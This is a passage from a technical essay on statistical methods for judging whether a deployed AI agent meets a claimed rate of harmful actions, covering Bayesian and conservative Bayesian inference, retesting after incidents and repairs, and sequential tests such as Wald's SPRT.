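An assessor who was 95% sure of the claim had odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. Dividing by 4.07 leaves odds of about 4.7 to 1, so the assessor should now be about 82% sure. One incident isn't enough to reject the claim at the 5% level, because an agent with the claimed rate has a 9.5% chance of at least one incident in 100,000 sessions.

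The answer depends heavily on the rival rate.

| Rival rate, per million | Likelihood ratio against the claim | Belief in the claim, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 10 | 4.1 | 82% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 99.97% |

A rate of two per million is so close to the claimed rate that one incident barely helps to distinguish them. An agent with a rate of 100 per million would average ten incidents in this many sessions, so a record with only one is strong evidence for the claim over that rate. Ten per million fits the record best and gives the highest ratio of any rival, because it would produce exactly one incident on average. A critic who picks the rival after seeing the record can therefore always make the incident look as damaging as possible. It is fairer to choose the rival beforehand, perhaps from the failure rates of similar agents, or to spread the 5% of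 doubt over several rates.

The result also depends on what the assessor believes the rate to be if the claim is true. The calculation above assumed exactly one per million, but the claim allows lower rates too. If the assessor thought the agent's rate was either 0.1 or ten per million, the likelihood ratio would be 37, and belief in the claim would fall from 95% to 34%. A developer who privately expects its agent to be ten times safer than it claims should be much more worried by an early incident than one who expects it only just to meet the claim.

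One incident after three million sessions has a very different meaning. It weakens the case for the claimed rate, but no higher rate explains the record better. The record is about ten times as probable under the claimed rate as under a rate of two per million, and rates above two per million fit even worse. With no incidents, the factor would have been 20.

Someone who had good reason to believe a claim can also reasonably still believe it after a test rejects it. One incident in 51,000 sessions is just enough to reject the developer's claim at the 5% level, but it is only about 7.5 times as probable under even the best-fitting alternative rate as under the claimed one. An assessor who was 95% sure of the claim beforehand should still be 72% sure. The evidence against management's figure for the Shuttle was much stronger. One loss in 25 flights was nearly 800 times as probable under the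 engineers' figure as under management's, so someone who had been 95% sure of management's figure and gave the engineers' figure the other 5% should have been about 2% sure of management's after the accident.

Probabilities like these can guide a decision before there are enough incidents to reject the claim. Suppose that keeping an agent in service when its rate is ten per million would do ten times as much harm as pausing an agent that meets its claim. Pausing is then better if the probability of the higher rate is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Before the incident, the assessor put that probability at 5% and should have let the agent run. After one incident in 100,000 sessions, it is 18%, so the assessor should pause the agent even though one incident is not enough to reject the developer's claim.

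## How can earlier evidence count without a made-up prior?

Confidence bounds use only the field record, but a developer has usually also tested the agent, reviewed its permission checks and perhaps run earlier versions for years. A Bayesian assessor can include this evidence in the prior, but with few or no incidents, the conclusion depends mostly on that prior.

A full prior gives a probability for every range of failure rates, and hardly anyone knows that much. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true failure rate of the reliable ones.

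Choosing a prior that looks pessimistic doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that the agent has no fault that could lead to a seriously harmful action. If it does have one, the assessor assumes a uniform prior for its failure rate, and so expects a faulty agent to do serious harm in half of its sessions. But an agent that bad would usually do serious harm within the first few sessions, so after only 18 clean sessions the assessor would be 95% sure that the agent can never fail. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of such a prior deceptive.

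### A few beliefs and their worst case

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs the earlier evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and each would lead to a different conclusion after the field data come in. CBI reports the worst of these conclusions. If it is good enough, the assessor doesn't have to choose among the priors.

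The method grew out of an argument about licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The original requirement allowed the software in the reactor's main protection system to fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence justified high confidence in this figure, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. At one stage people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked whether such reasoning is ever valid.

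Before the system has run at all, it is nearly useless. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x that the failure probability is below y. The worst prior that fits this belief puts probability 1 − x on y itself and probability x on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy,

which is always larger than the doubt x. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident of 1 in 10,000.

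A small chance that a system is very unsafe can account for most of its expected risk. Strigini (2025) illustrates this with new airliners. If 90% of newly certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred flights, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand per flight, nearly all of it from the unsafe 10%.

Failure-free operation soon rules out the worst possibilities. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls from about 1 in 95 at the start to about 1 in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure.

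Strigini and Povyakalo started from a different belief, the probability that the software has no relevant faults at all. Fault-free software never fails, so 90% confidence that the software is fault-free guarantees at least a 90% chance that it will handle any number of demands without failing. Operation without failures raises this minimum. If a fleet of cars runs for a year without a failure of some safety system, the worst-case chance of another year without one is above 80% for someone who was initially 50% confident that the system was fault-free, and above 95% for someone who was initially 90% confident. The approach suits products simple enough for their makers to get completely right, which might include a small program that checks the agent's permissions but not a language model.

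### How many clean sessions are enough?

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies CBI to a claimed failure rate, p. The assessor states an engineering goal, a prior confidence, and a lower limit on the true failure rate. The engineering goal, ε, is the rate the developers tried to achieve, which is normally much stricter than p. The prior confidence, θ, is the probability that the system meets this goal. The true rate cannot be below the lower limit because software cannot prevent some causes of failure, such as hardware failure.

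The proof is a search for the prior that fits these beliefs and leaves the least confidence in the claim. Any prior that fits can be replaced by another that also fits, gives the same confidence, and puts all its probability on three rates: one that meets the goal, one between the goal and the claimed rate, and one above the claimed rate. Probability on the middle rate supports the claim, so moving it above the claimed rate lowers that confidence. The worst-case prior therefore puts probability θ on a rate that meets the goal and 1 − θ on a rate above the claimed rate.

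The last step is to set each of these two rates at the value that most weakens the claim. A clean record is more likely at lower rates, so it gives the least support to the goal itself, ε, among the rates that meet the goal, and the most support to a rate barely above p among those that break the claim. The worst prior therefore puts probability θ on ε and 1 − θ on p. The lower limit doesn't affect this result and matters only after an incident.

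By Bayes' theorem, confidence in the claim after n clean sessions is at least

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

This is easier to read as odds. For small rates,

c / (1 − c) ≈ [θ / (1 − θ)] × e^(n(p − ε)),

so the odds in favour of the claim are the prior odds on the goal multiplied by a factor that grows with clean use. Solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε).

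*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses this result to revisit RAND's figure of 275 million miles. The claimed rate is again that of human drivers, and the goal is a hundred times lower. An assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the claim if their prior confidence in the goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

Now suppose that our agent's developer aimed for 1 harmful action in 100 million sessions, and that the assessor is 90% confident it succeeded. The number of clean sessions needed for 95% confidence in the claim of one in a million is

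n ≈ ln(19/9) / 0.00000099 ≈ 755,000,

about a quarter of the three million that the rule of three requires. The answer depends strongly on the prior confidence.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 755,000 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who gives even odds that the goal is met needs almost exactly as many sessions as under the rule of three. One who is 95% sure needs no field data, because they are already at least that sure of the looser claim.

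The saving in sessions comes entirely from the prior. An agent that fails at the claimed rate has a 47% chance of completing 755,000 sessions without an incident, so this record only about doubles the odds that the claim is true, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. If the assessor should have started at even odds, the same record would justify only 68% confidence in the claim.

Making the goal stricter, by contrast, hardly helps. With 90% confidence in a goal of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100 million, the assessor would need 830,000 clean sessions, only 10% more. The looser goal will often be the better one to use, because anyone can be at least as confident in it. If the assessor is 93% confident in it, fewer than 400,000 clean sessions are enough.

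The two-point prior implies that almost every failure rate is impossible, and nobody has to believe it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an assessor could have held this prior without contradicting the stated beliefs, and that the doubt it leaves would then be justified. To dismiss that doubt, a developer has to produce evidence for a further belief that rules out the prior.

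### Where does the prior confidence come from?

Even if the number CBI requires is made up, using it is an improvement on a made-up distribution, because people can argue about one number more easily than about a whole curve and can see how much depends on it. The number still needs a source, though.

One possible source is structured expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad describe interviews in which experts consider how surprised they would be by various failures, given the evidence about how a team built and tested the software. A major American study of nuclear risk used such formal methods where data were lacking. These methods let others inspect a judgement, but they don't produce a single correct probability, so the assessor should repeat the calculation with other defensible values. For our agent, lowering the probability from 90% to 80% doubles the number of sessions needed.

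The developer's track record is another source of earlier evidence. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats a development process as if it drew each program at random from all the programs it could have produced. Earlier products are then a sample of what the process delivers. After n successes in n products, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so eight successes out of eight would give 90% confidence in the ninth product.

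However, this requires someone to know that the first eight were successes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best evidence for an earlier product may be a long record without failures. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100 million for a single earlier agent takes about 300 million failure-free sessions. A service with ten million sessions a day could accumulate them in a month, but few services are that large. Even then, a new model may differ so much from its predecessors that their records are little evidence of how it will perform.

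A system's design may be the most promising source of prior confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests relying on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The equivalent for an office agent might be a simple program that blocks any deletion or payment that the customer hasn't approved. This could justify high confidence about deletions and payments, but not about harmful emails that the program has no way to recognise.

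Turning a whole safety case into a probability is harder still. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a seven-element fragment of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment, an assessor needed 99.3% confidence in each element, and to be 90% confident they would need about 98.5%. According to the paper, overall confidence in a complete case could easily drop very low, even to zero. It therefore looks very hard at present to justify 90% prior confidence that a new kind of agent fails only once in 100 million sessions.

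Even a thorough assessment may be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Developers can limit the damage by extending use in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. At certification, the evidence has to give enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

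*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes managing the release of a new type of system in this way, so that the risk stays acceptable at every stage. A developer could do the same with an agent by starting with a few customers. Those customers would still be at risk if the initial confidence was misplaced, so staging doesn't justify starting with weak evidence.

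### Claims stricter than the goal

Under CBI, if the assessor's only prior belief is 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million, no amount of clean use will support a claim of 1 in 200 million. The assessor hasn't specified how that 90% is spread below 1 in 100 million, so the worst-case prior puts none of it below 1 in 200 million. The rule of three, which uses no prior, would support the same claim after 600 million clean sessions.

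Claims slightly looser than the goal also require a lot of testing. For a claim of 1 in 90 million, the assessor would need about 670 million clean sessions with CBI, compared with 270 million under the rule of three. CBI therefore requires less testing than the rule of three only when the goal is well below the claimed rate.

Bishop and colleagues noticed the problem in their first version of the method and thought most experts would find it too conservative. After enough use without failures, a real expert would presumably come to believe that the failure rate was below any figure fixed in advance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* responds that limited beliefs can justify only limited conclusions, and that an assessor with evidence for a lower rate should add a further belief to reflect it.

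That seems right, but the further belief may be hard to supply. The assessor could state a probability that the rate is below some much lower figure, but experts are known to be poor at judging the extreme ends of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable giving a probability that the system has no faults, since a simple design and a formal proof are evidence of this. In their example, the expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 2,000, and a thousand demands without a failure bring the worst-case chance of failure down to about 1 in 1,980. If the same expert also gives even odds that the system is fault-free, the worst case falls to about 1 in 5,300.

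For a complex agent, the assessor may have neither belief. The assessor can then fall back on the frequentist bound, as long as everyone remembers that its 95% doesn't mean the same thing as a Bayesian 95%.

### A worst case for one question only

A prior that gives the most pessimistic answer to one question can give an optimistic answer to another. For example, after the agent has run 10,000 clean sessions, an assessor with the same 90% confidence in a goal of 1 in 100 million may want to know, among other things, how likely the claim is to be true and what failure rate to expect, given everything known so far.

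For the first question, the worst prior puts the 10% of doubt just above one failure per million sessions. An agent with that rate would rarely fail in ten thousand sessions, so a clean record leaves confidence in the claim at only about 90%. For the average rate, the worst prior puts the doubt at about 100 failures per million. An agent with that rate would do far more harm and still have a fair chance of a clean record. The worst-case average is then about 3.9 failures per million.

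Swapping the two priors produces serious errors. With the first prior, the average rate is 0.11 per million, which is 36 times too low. With the second, confidence in the claim rises to 96%, because 10,000 clean sessions are decent evidence against a rate of 100 per million. A developer who made this mistake could announce 95% confidence after 10,000 sessions, when 755,000 are needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that such errors are always optimistic, because the worst-case prior by definition gives the most pessimistic result. Anyone who uses CBI therefore needs a theorem for the quantity they want to report.

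The guarantee also covers only the evidence and statistical model used in the calculation. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independent tests can make Bayesian assessments extremely optimistic, and they showed how to include doubt about that assumption in CBI. This matters for AI agents, whose tasks can depend on one another through memory or tools. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a set of priors, because the choice of a single one is often controversial, and reports the range of results. But its method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, and it excludes agents with this kind of dependence between tasks.

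### The chance of getting through the next sessions

A customer may care less about the failure rate than about whether the agent will get through the coming month without an incident. Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with an assessor's probabilities for any number of ranges of the failure rate. They then find the smallest chance of no failure in the next m demands that is consistent with those probabilities and the record so far.

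After a clean record, one failure rate is the most dangerous. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate will probably survive the next m demands too. The worst prior puts each range's probability as close to the most dangerous rate as the range allows. That rate depends on how many demands ahead the assessor is looking.

With the same two beliefs as before, and after 755,000 clean sessions from our agent, the method guarantees a 97% chance that the next 755,000 will also be clean. For the next ten million, the guarantee is about 83%. The most dangerous failure rate is close to one per million sessions in the first case and 0.3 per million in the second, because the longer period gives rarer failures more chances to occur.

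Salako and Muhammad also measured how much an ordinary prior can contribute unnoticed. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough to be 99% sure that software will handle the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. An assessor who holds only those three beliefs needs 46,861 clean demands to reach the same conclusion. The uniform prior's assumptions about how probability is spread within each range had taken the place of about 42,000 clean demands.

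## How much clean operation makes up for an incident?

A claim that has lost its support after an incident can regain it, because each further clean session lowers the upper bound on the failure rate. Under the classical bound, our agent needs 4.74 million sessions in total if it has had one incident, compared with three million if it has had none. Other methods require many more sessions, and all of them need an assumption about how the developer's repair affected the agent.

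### Starting the test again

Littlewood and Wright studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after one of them took part in discussions about a nuclear reactor. The reactor's emergency shutdown software was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The utility owned a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and the plan was to run 5,000 without a failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands would have been enough for 99% confidence that the software met the requirement.

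The regulator wouldn't accept software with a known fault, so after a failure the utility would have to repair the software and test it again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and give it the same test. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, even though it gives the utility no credit for the demands that the software handled before it failed.

Their alternative is to keep counting demands after a failure. Reaching 99% confidence takes 6,635 demands in total with one failure and 8,402 with two, regardless of when the failures occur. If the software fails once, on demand 1,000, it has to handle another 5,635 without failing, about a thousand more than if the test started again. If it fails on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, it needs only another 2,033, so starting again would be stricter. The two rules require the same number of further demands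 if the failure comes on demand 2,033.

The agent also needs fewer additional clean sessions when the incident happens later. It needs 4.24 million more after an incident at session 500,000 and 1.84 million more after one at session 2.9 million.

Restarting the test after an early failure is too lenient because it discards unfavorable evidence. The failure may mean that the developers did poor work or that the design is too complicated, and fixing one fault solves neither problem. Restarting can also let an inadequate agent pass through repeated attempts. An agent that fails slightly more often than claimed has about a 5% chance of completing three million sessions without an incident. If its developer may restart the test after every incident, the agent will probably pass within 14 attempts.

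Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, considered a similar test for a later reactor design. According to ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the protection system's equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator. If all 50,000 were clean, they would give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. With one failure, reaching the same confidence would take about 66,000 tests.

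### Making every failure lengthen the test

Software that fails on the last demand of its test then faces a second test less than half as long, which is odd. Littlewood and Wright trace this to stating the requirement as 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. That leaves a 1% chance that the probability is higher, possibly as high as 1. The requirement therefore doesn't determine how likely the software is to get through a year without failing, which is what a regulator needs to know.

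They prefer to require a prediction, such as a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands. For a system that runs continuously and has had j failures in a time t₀, a uniform prior makes the chance of no failure in a further time t

[t₀ / (t₀ + t)]^(j + 1).

With no failures, this is the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for ultra-reliable systems. When t is much shorter than t₀, the chance of a failure is roughly (j + 1) × t/t₀. To keep that chance at its old level, t₀ has to grow to twice its original length after the first failure and three times after the second. Each failure therefore requires about as much additional clean operation as the original test.

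In the reactor example, a clean run of 4,602 demands just meets the requirement for the next 46. One failure raises the total number of demands required to 9,229, and two raise it to 13,855. Even if the failure comes on demand 4,602, the system must then complete 4,627 more demands without failure, slightly more than in the original test. Littlewood and Wright prove that the further testing needed after a failure exceeds the original test for any prediction covering more than one demand.

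After three million clean sessions, our agent has a 95% chance of completing the next 158,000 without an incident. After one incident, it needs 6.08 million sessions in total to return to 95%, and after two it needs 9.16 million.

Littlewood and Wright think the prediction is the better requirement for safety-critical systems. That seems right for deciding whether to keep the agent running. But the developer's claim is about a rate, so someone who only wants to know whether the record supports it can use the confidence bound.

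### Does a repair deserve credit?

All these totals assume that the repaired software is exactly as likely to fail as before. Littlewood and Wright assume this because nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed. The little evidence available suggests that some faults cause failures thousands of times more often than others, so a successful repair may remove almost none of the risk.

This incident should stay in the count even if the developer has repaired its cause and it can't happen again. Every incident has a cause, so a developer who drops each incident after repairing its cause will always have a clean record. Suppose our agent has a thousand equally rare faults that together produce three harmful actions per million sessions. Each repair lowers that rate by only 0.003 per million. After ten incidents and ten successful repairs, the agent still fails almost three times as often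 as its developer claims.

Some repairs justify lowering the estimated failure rate. If the developer traces the deletions to a certain kind of spreadsheet, knows how often sessions contain one, and can show that the agent now handles them safely, it knows how much of the failure rate it has removed. It should lower the estimate by only that amount, because the repair is no evidence that the agent's other faults are rare.

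Littlewood and Wright admit that their assumption is not fully cautious, because a repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. They thought this would be hard to model and left it out. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues later took up a related problem in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developing a conservative Bayesian method for assessing a replacement that people believe to be better than the old system.

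*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) gives a formula for the danger when AI systems repair code. Let q be the probability that a program is correct. If a revision mends a wrong program with probability α and breaks a correct one with probability β, it changes q by

(1 − q)α − qβ.

When q is high, few faults remain, so a change has more opportunity to do harm than good. In the paper's example, the AI receives an error report from an earlier version of a program that is now correct, and it puts the old fault back.

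We can apply the same formula to the kinds of task that an agent handles. Suppose it handles 999 kinds safely and one unsafely, and retraining has a 90% chance of fixing the unsafe kind and a 0.1% chance of making each of the others unsafe. On average, retraining fixes 0.9 kinds and makes about one other unsafe. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a permission check in ordinary code may be easier to trust than a retrained model.

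A good record of past updates also gives little reassurance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out that an improving trend in self-driving cars doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. Anyone who extrapolates the trend won't notice a bad update until the next failure.

Littlewood and Wright's assumption of no change is a compromise between these possibilities. It seems reasonable after a small repair but hard to defend after the developer has replaced the model.

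### The worst case after an incident

An assessor using CBI, with 90% prior confidence that the agent met a goal of 1 failure in 100 million sessions, needed only 755,000 clean sessions to support the developer's claim. If this assessor also believes that the agent's true failure rate can't be lower than 1 in 10 billion, one incident raises the requirement to about 10 million sessions in total.

| Incidents | Classical bound | Prediction rule | CBI |
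|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 0.76 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 6.1 million | 10.0 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 9.2 million | 19.2 million |

The worst-case prior still puts 90% of its probability on one rate that meets the goal and 10% on a rate that breaks the claim. After a clean record, the first rate is the goal itself. After an incident, it is the lower limit, because the safer we assume a good agent to be, the less likely it is to have an incident, and the more an incident counts against the agent being good.

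Let x be that position, p the claimed rate, θ the prior confidence in the goal, and n the total number of sessions, including one with an incident. For exposures like these, the guaranteed confidence c satisfies

c / (1 − c) ≈ [θ / (1 − θ)] × (x / p) × e^(n(p − x)).

If x is 1 in 10 billion, x/p is 1/10,000, so the incident is 10,000 times less likely at x than at the claimed rate. The prior odds are 9 to 1 and the assessor wants 19 to 1, so the last factor has to reach about 21,000, which takes 9.96 million sessions. If the incident came just after the 755,000 clean sessions, the guaranteed confidence would drop from 95% to about 0.2%.

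If the assessor knew that a good agent would fail at exactly the goal rate, the total would be 5.4 million sessions. The other 4.6 million come from the assumption that a good agent might be a hundred times safer than the goal. Each tenfold reduction in the lower limit on the failure rate adds another 2.3 million. Oddly, after an incident, evidence that the agent can't be extremely safe helps the developer, because it makes the incident easier to reconcile with a good agent. The total also falls, to about 8.3 million, if the assessor can justify a more detailed belief that puts half of the 90% above 1 in a billion.

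With no lower limit, recovery is impossible. In 2025 Salako and Muhammad noted the same problem with Strigini and Povyakalo's method, which starts from a probability that the software has no faults. One failure proves that there is a fault. The assessor has stated no belief about how often faulty software fails, so the worst case is software that fails nearly every time, and the guaranteed chance of future success is zero. Recovery requires evidence that the software is very reliable, though not perfect.

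Under CBI, the first failure doesn't always add so much to the number of demands required. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison with a uniform prior, one failure raised the CBI total only from 46,861 demands to 52,320, while the total under the uniform prior doubled. Their assessor had started out 99.99% sure that the software failed on more than 1 in 10,000 demands, so a failure was no surprise. An incident adds the most when the assessor began with high confidence in the software.

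### Deaths on the road

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* makes the same calculation for self-driving cars. The assessor is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers and believes they can't do better than one death in a million billion miles. After one death, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles with CBI and 1.15 billion with a uniform prior, which here gives almost the same answer as the classical bound. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, 20% below the human rate, takes 78.9 billion miles with CBI and 6.4 billion with a uniform prior.

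The paper also lists much shorter "classical" distances of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles. At those distances, the observed death rate would roughly equal the claimed rate, so the upper bound would be above the claimed rate and the record couldn't support the claim.

The paper defends the larger CBI figures as serving public safety, because they contain no hidden optimism. That defence is fair after one death, but less so after 43. Cars at the claimed rate would kill about 688 people in 78.9 billion miles, so a record of 43 deaths is overwhelming evidence that the true rate is lower. CBI needs so many miles because its worst prior allows only two possibilities, cars that almost never kill anyone and cars whose death rate is just too high to meet the claim, and 43 deaths are nearly impossible for the first. Real assessors would conclude that the true rate was somewhere in between. An assessor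 who expects some deaths should state beliefs about those middle rates before the cars go into use.

The paper also gives a formula for how many extra miles make up for one death after a long clean record. More clean miles support a stricter claim, and making up for the death means driving far enough to support that claim again. By that formula, cars with 69 million clean miles, just enough to support the claim that they match human drivers, would need about 1.5 billion more. The extra distance peaks at about 66 billion miles for cars that had driven some 20 billion, then falls to about nine billion for cars that had driven 100 billion, and stays close to that for any longer record.

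The curve falls because cars that only just met the goal would be expected to kill about 12 people in 106 billion miles, so a single death over that distance no longer counts so heavily against the cars having met it. The curve settles at one divided by the goal rate, whatever the assessor's prior confidence. For our agent, that would be 100 million sessions.

### Records that omit the type of failure

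CBI's guarantee doesn't cover details missing from the record. In 2026 Salako and Muhammad studied records that give the number of failures but not their type. Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or not intervening when it should. The type may be missing because it is expensive to establish, or because somebody collected the data for another purpose.

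Distinguishing between types of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, it can determine whether confidence in the claim can recover. Suppose the assessor has a lower limit only for the monitor's total failure probability. A good monitor might then fail only by staying silent, never by intervening wrongly. A single wrong intervention rules out such a monitor, so the worst-case confidence in the claim falls to zero, and no amount of clean operation can restore it. An assessor with the same beliefs who knew only that one failure had occurred would calculate that confidence could recover.

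A separate lower limit for each type makes recovery possible again, though it may still take far longer. In one of Salako and Muhammad's cases, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. It then needs about 10 trillion more to recover, roughly a thousand times as many as in the calculation without types.

The difference is much smaller for our agent. Suppose its harmful actions are either deletions or payments, the rate of each has a lower limit of 1 in 20 billion sessions, and the one incident is a payment. The total number of sessions needed rises from 10.0 million to 10.8 million. If only the combined rate had a lower limit, the developer could never regain support for its claim.

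If the type of a failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest value. This keeps the result conservative, but under the weaker belief the lowest value is zero.

A zero of this kind is hard to accept as a judgment of the agent, because with fine enough categories every incident is the first of its type. The type could be a payment, a payment in euros, or a payment in euros to a new supplier. An assessor with no lower limit for such narrow types would have to give up on the claim after any incident. It makes more sense to use a few broad types with different causes. Before anyone can calculate how much clean use makes up for a harmful payment, the assessor needs evidence about how rare such payments could be in an agent that meets its goal.

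## What if the count is checked continuously?

The thresholds for rejecting a claim have so far assumed a single check, at an exposure fixed in advance. Few people monitor a deployed agent that way. Somebody looks at the count after every incident, or a dashboard recalculates it every week, and each extra check makes it more likely that the count will exceed the limit at some point by chance.

### How often repeated checks reject a true claim

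Suppose our agent fails at exactly the claimed rate of one per million sessions, and an assessor applies the 5% test after every incident. The assessor rejects the claim if the first incident comes within 51,000 sessions, the second within 355,000, or the third within 818,000, and so on. The first condition alone is met 5% of the time. To find the total chance of rejection, we can track the probability of each incident count from one threshold to the next, removing the cases already rejected.

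| Sessions so far | Chance that the assessor has rejected the true claim |
|---|---|
| 51,000 | 5.0% |
| 355,000 | 8.6% |
| 818,000 | 11.1% |
| 1.97 million | 14.5% |
| 3 million | 16.0% |
| 10 million | about 22% |

A single check at three million sessions would wrongly reject the claim only 3.4% of the time. Weekly checks cause fewer false rejections than checks after every incident, but still too many. If the agent runs 100,000 sessions a week and the assessor checks every week for 30 weeks, the chance of a false rejection is 12%, and it keeps growing as long as the checks continue. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary test continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

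Repeated checks can also help a developer whose claim is false. If the developer recalculates the upper bound every day and announces success as soon as it falls to one per million, the claim has an 11% chance of appearing supported at some point in the agent's first eight million sessions, even if the agent fails slightly more often than claimed.

The assessor can avoid this problem by using sequential tests, whose error rates hold however often someone checks the count. Refusing to check before the planned exposure would also avoid it, but that is a worse option when the agent may be harming people.

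### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945 for quality control in factories, was the first widely used sequential test. It compares the claimed rate with one alternative, here three incidents per million sessions. The assessor allows a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true and a 10% chance of accepting it if the alternative is true. These limits should reflect how serious each mistake would be.

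After k incidents in t million sessions, the record is

3^k × e^(−2t)

times as probable under the rival rate as under the claimed one. The test keeps score with the logarithm of this ratio:

score = 1.10k − 2t.

Each incident adds 1.10 to the score, and each million sessions subtracts 2. The assessor rejects the claim when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, and accepts it when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.

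A score of 2.89 means that the record is 18 times as probable under the rival rate as under the claimed rate. Every record that leads to rejection is therefore at least 18 times as probable under the rival rate. If the test rejects the claim 90% of the time under the rival rate, it rejects it at most 90%/18, or 5%, of the time under the claimed rate. The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

Two incidents are never enough to reject the claim, because they add only 2.20 to the score. Three are enough if they occur within about the first 203,000 sessions, four within the first 752,000, and five within the first 1.30 million. If there are no incidents, the assessor accepts the claim after 1.13 million sessions. A single incident after 500,000 sessions would raise the score from −1.00 to 0.10 and delay acceptance until session 1.68 million.

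Wald's limits are slightly inexact because an incident usually pushes the score past the upper limit. By my calculation, the test rejects the claim about 3.4% of the time when it is true and accepts it about 10.2% of the time when the rate is three per million. The test needs an average of 2.3 million sessions to reach a decision if the claim is true and 2.1 million if the rate is three per million. A single check with the same planned error rates would need 3.9 million.

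Wald's test needs fewer sessions partly because it only has to distinguish the claimed rate from one specific higher rate. Accepting the claim therefore doesn't mean that the data support it. After 1.13 million sessions without a failure, the ordinary upper bound is still 2.7 per million, so a rate of three per million is unlikely but a rate of two is quite possible. An agent with a rate of two per million has about an even chance of passing the test. A developer who announced that the agent had passed would need to add that the alternative was three times the claimed rate.

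The result also depends heavily on the rival rate. If the assessor had chosen ten per million, out of concern only about very unreliable agents, the test would accept an agent with a rate of three per million about three-quarters of the time.

### Letting the data choose the rival

Vaccine safety researchers face this problem because nobody knows beforehand how much a new vaccine might raise the risk of a rare illness. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which looks for such risks in health records, adopted sequential probability ratio tests because it planned to check its data every week. It has since mostly used a version called the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT).

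Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out how it works. At each check, the test uses whichever higher rate fits the record best. With c incidents and an expected count of μ, that rate is c/μ times the claimed one, and the score is

μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

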